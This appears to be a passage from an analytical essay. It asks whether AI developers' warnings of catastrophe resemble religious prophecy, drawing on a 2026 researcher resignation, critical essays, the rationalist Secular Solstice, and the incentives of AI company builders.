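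People who stop talking like prophets may still claim a prophet's authority. Hao (2025), in *Silicon Valley Is at an Inflection Point*, writes that AI companies claim that "they alone" have the scientific and moral clarity to control the technology. The companies' history supports her. According to *The Singularity Paradox*, OpenAI's founders wanted to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic's wanted to stop OpenAI, and xAI's wanted to stop Anthropic. These groups can't all be the safest people to build AGI, so most of them must be wrong to think they are.

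Anthropic makes a more modest claim, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world is better off with careful developers among the leaders. This could be true of a company that was only somewhat better than its rivals. But another competitor also makes everyone hurry. Let $r$ be the risk of catastrophe if a careless rival builds AGI first and $c$ the risk if the careful company does. If the careful company has a probability $w$ of winning, and its presence in the race adds $d$ to the risk whoever wins, then joining makes the world safer only if

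$$w(r - c) > d.$$

Suppose that $r$ is 20 per cent, $c$ is 10 per cent and $w$ is 30 per cent. Joining then helps only if the extra haste adds less than 3 percentage points of risk. Nobody knows these figures, and the people who estimate $c$ believe in their own carefulness and have a great deal of money at stake.

Amodei acknowledges the danger from people like himself. The threats he lists include a "rogue corporate actor" that uses AI to dominate the world and an economy in which AI radically concentrates wealth. He wants governments to impose some rules on every company, which he would have less reason to want if he thought that he alone was fit to decide. Quartz nevertheless reads the 2026 essay partly as a "positioning statement" that presents Anthropic as the only company worrying out loud about a gold rush it is helping to lead, though an essay that is good for business can also be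 sincere.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The dispute became much more public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. His post soon had more than 115 million views.

Two senior colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads its research on overseeing very capable AIs, added that employees in more senior roles were generally more worried. Fortune (2026) notes that earlier resignations had mostly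 embarrassed OpenAI, while Anthropic had presented itself as the company most concerned with safety.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate with no published calculation. It is more pessimistic than the median estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey, which also covered disempowerment and set no ten-year limit. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls the warnings vague and impossible to validate, but says it is reckless to dismiss people who have seen unreleased models.

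Critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that only rich companies could afford to follow. Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, called the affair a psy-op. The theory fits Coxon badly, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest and no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. But he kept shares in OpenAI, which might profit from the same excitement. Hubinger and Marks still work at Anthropic, but admitting that the company has no plan for the central problem would be poor advertising.

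Large companies could benefit from strict rules even if every warning were honest, so sincerity doesn't rule out self-interest. Sincere warnings also raise the more uncomfortable question of why people who believe them continue to build AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport put this objection bluntly in the title of *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

Coxon blamed competition. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected companies under pressure to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify carrying on. This reflects the same belief that led people to found the companies, that they were better suited to the work than their rivals. The researchers' statement that AI could kill *all* humans is good evidence that they did not expect special treatment,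 since it includes them.

### Essays that call the industry a faith

A month before Coxon resigned, Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, compared the industry to a "burned-over district", a name for the part of New York State that had repeated religious revivals in the nineteenth century. He likens the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company to a feud between sects. He explains this by arguing that technology companies used to sell people the means to do things, but superintelligence has become an end in itself. He cites an early text in which the teenage Yudkowsky called the pursuit of superintelligence the "Interim Meaning of Life".

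This describes the young Yudkowsky well but the movement's current beliefs poorly, because Yudkowsky considers his writing from that period obsolete and wants the pursuit to stop. Amodei's essays also treat AI mainly as a means of curing diseases and ending poverty.

Nils Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026) responds to Coxon. Its title borrows from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought that Marxists and fascists were trying to bring about the end of history themselves instead of leaving it to God. Gilman sees the same ambition in Silicon Valley, where "a small caste of initiates" believes that it is overseeing the last judgement, and where chief executives get to feel like prophets. To show how such people weigh risks for everyone else, he repeats a story he heard from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the unnamed head of an AI company regarded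 a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best available outcome because nothing smaller would make governments act.

Gilman is persuasive about the flattering role the forecast gives executives, but he overlooks how differently the "initiates" in his comparison behave. Fascist and communist leaders silenced people who doubted the cause, whereas Anthropic's researchers said publicly that their employer might help to kill everyone, and two of them kept their jobs, at least at the time. Gilman also reports Hubinger's estimate as the chance of extinction "this decade", which shortens Hubinger's ten-year period to about four years.

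Gilman's essay introduces a conversation with Kevin Kelly, who proposed the Maes-Garreau law. Kelly finds it "kind of silly" that people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects slow and uneven improvement in which every solution brings new problems. He also argues that people can recognise a singularity only afterwards, just as nobody noticed language changing the world when it first appeared. On an exponential curve, which doubles steadily, every point looks like the moment before take-off, but this isn't true of a hard takeoff, in which the doublings speed up.

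The essayist Sam Kahn focuses on how the vision affects everyone else. He thinks technology companies are producing an "end times scenario" and coercing the rest of society into accepting it, so that heavy investment makes the prophecy come true. His main example is Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036, which he reads as a sermon rather than economics. Preachers who expected the millennium also told people to give their money away. Kahn notes that the prediction is convenient for Musk, who sells cars and rockets.

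Musk's prediction has a date, though, so people can check it in ten years. Kahn's point about consent is stronger. A preacher in the street is easier to ignore than an industry that changes people's jobs, their children's schools and the price of their electricity.

People inside the industry also use the religious charge against one another. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home. The man police arrested had named Yudkowsky as an influence, and his parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky and other safety advocates condemned the attack. Andreessen wrote the same day that the preachers of an "apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence. He invests in technology companies, so he too stands to gain if the public sees safety advocates as a cult.

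### The Secular Solstice

The best evidence of ritual is the Bay Area Secular Solstice, a winter ceremony that Raymond Arnold invented for the rationalist community in 2011. Nearly 500 people attended it on 6 December 2025 at a music hall in Berkeley, California. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* describes a live band, a choir of 28 and chandeliers that dimmed as the speeches grew bleaker. At the lowest point, Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and whispered, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Then the lights slowly rose, and the evening ended with a song about leaving the dying sun behind.

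Arnold, a former Catholic who helps to run LessWrong, calls himself a "village priest". The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research. The event had hymns, readings and a congregation, so it resembled worship more closely than the pledges and mailing-list arguments in the previous section. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, links the event to Coxon's resignation. He thinks the public needs to understand this subculture before trusting its warnings, because its members staff the companies, safety institutes and charities that decide what "AI safety" means.

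The ceremony shows that some people who work on AI belong to a close community with its own songs and ways of facing death. One participant, Amanda Luce, wrote afterwards that the service "was for us" and "for the AI Doomers". In a discussion of an earlier ceremony, *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, a commenter told a Christian visitor that rejecting faith was an unofficial test for full membership in the community. But nobody on the stage suggested that members would survive when others didn't, and Arnold's "we" seems to have meant humanity.

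The ceremony also does not show that the forecast is false, since people respond religiously to real dangers too, as they did when they prayed about the atomic bomb. One speaker adapted an essay that C. S. Lewis, a Christian, wrote in 1948 about living under the threat of atomic war.

Ritual can still affect how much weight to give to people's agreement. Five hundred strangers who reached the same conclusion separately would be impressive, whereas five hundred friends may have persuaded one another. If $n$ people make equally good estimates, and $\rho$ measures how far their errors go together, their average is worth only as much as

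$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With 500 people and a modest $\rho$ of 0.2, that is about five. The same caution applies to three researchers from one company who warn of the same danger.

The audience didn't agree about everything. Anna Tchetchetkine, a director of the choir who works on policy at Google, said she was "not as doomy" as Arnold but found his fear plausible. Yudkowsky told the audience that going insane because the world is ending is "a skill issue". Arnold decided it wouldn't be healthy to make AI pessimism the theme every year. A small minority of those who gave feedback had felt annoyed or alienated. A group that punished doubt probably wouldn't have collected these complaints, let alone discussed them.

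### What the builders gain in any case

The part of the charge about wealth and power is the easiest to support, because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Axios calls the leading AI companies the fastest-growing in human history. Coxon said that Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, so even fairly junior staff can profit from the race. Executives at the leading companies also decide which models to build, when to release them and who may use the most capable ones. Davidson and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, somebody could use obedient AIs to seize political power.

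Some leaders are also well placed to benefit from the more distant promises. Altman has invested tens of millions of dollars in longevity research. If it leads to treatments, other people may eventually get them too, but he would probably get them before many others.

The possibility of extinction doesn't give builders and outsiders the same interests, even though all of them would die. Let $p$ be the chance that AI kills everyone, $L$ what a person would lose by dying, and $G$ what they would gain if all went well. Judged selfishly, the gamble is worth taking only if

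$$(1 - p)G > pL.$$

At Hubinger's minimum of 10 per cent, $G$ must be more than one-ninth of $L$. An executive who expects a vast fortune, fame and a much longer life might accept those odds, and so might a patient whose only hope is a cure that AI could discover. A healthy young person who expects to lose their job would be foolish to accept them.

In 2000, Yudkowsky tried to prevent this kind of conflict by requiring Singularitarians to share the fate of the majority. The companies' founders would die too if AI killed everyone, but they have not promised to share the majority's fate if AI makes them rich. The builders' sincere belief in the danger doesn't correct this imbalance, because it gives outsiders no vote on whether to take the risk and no share in the companies that profit from it.
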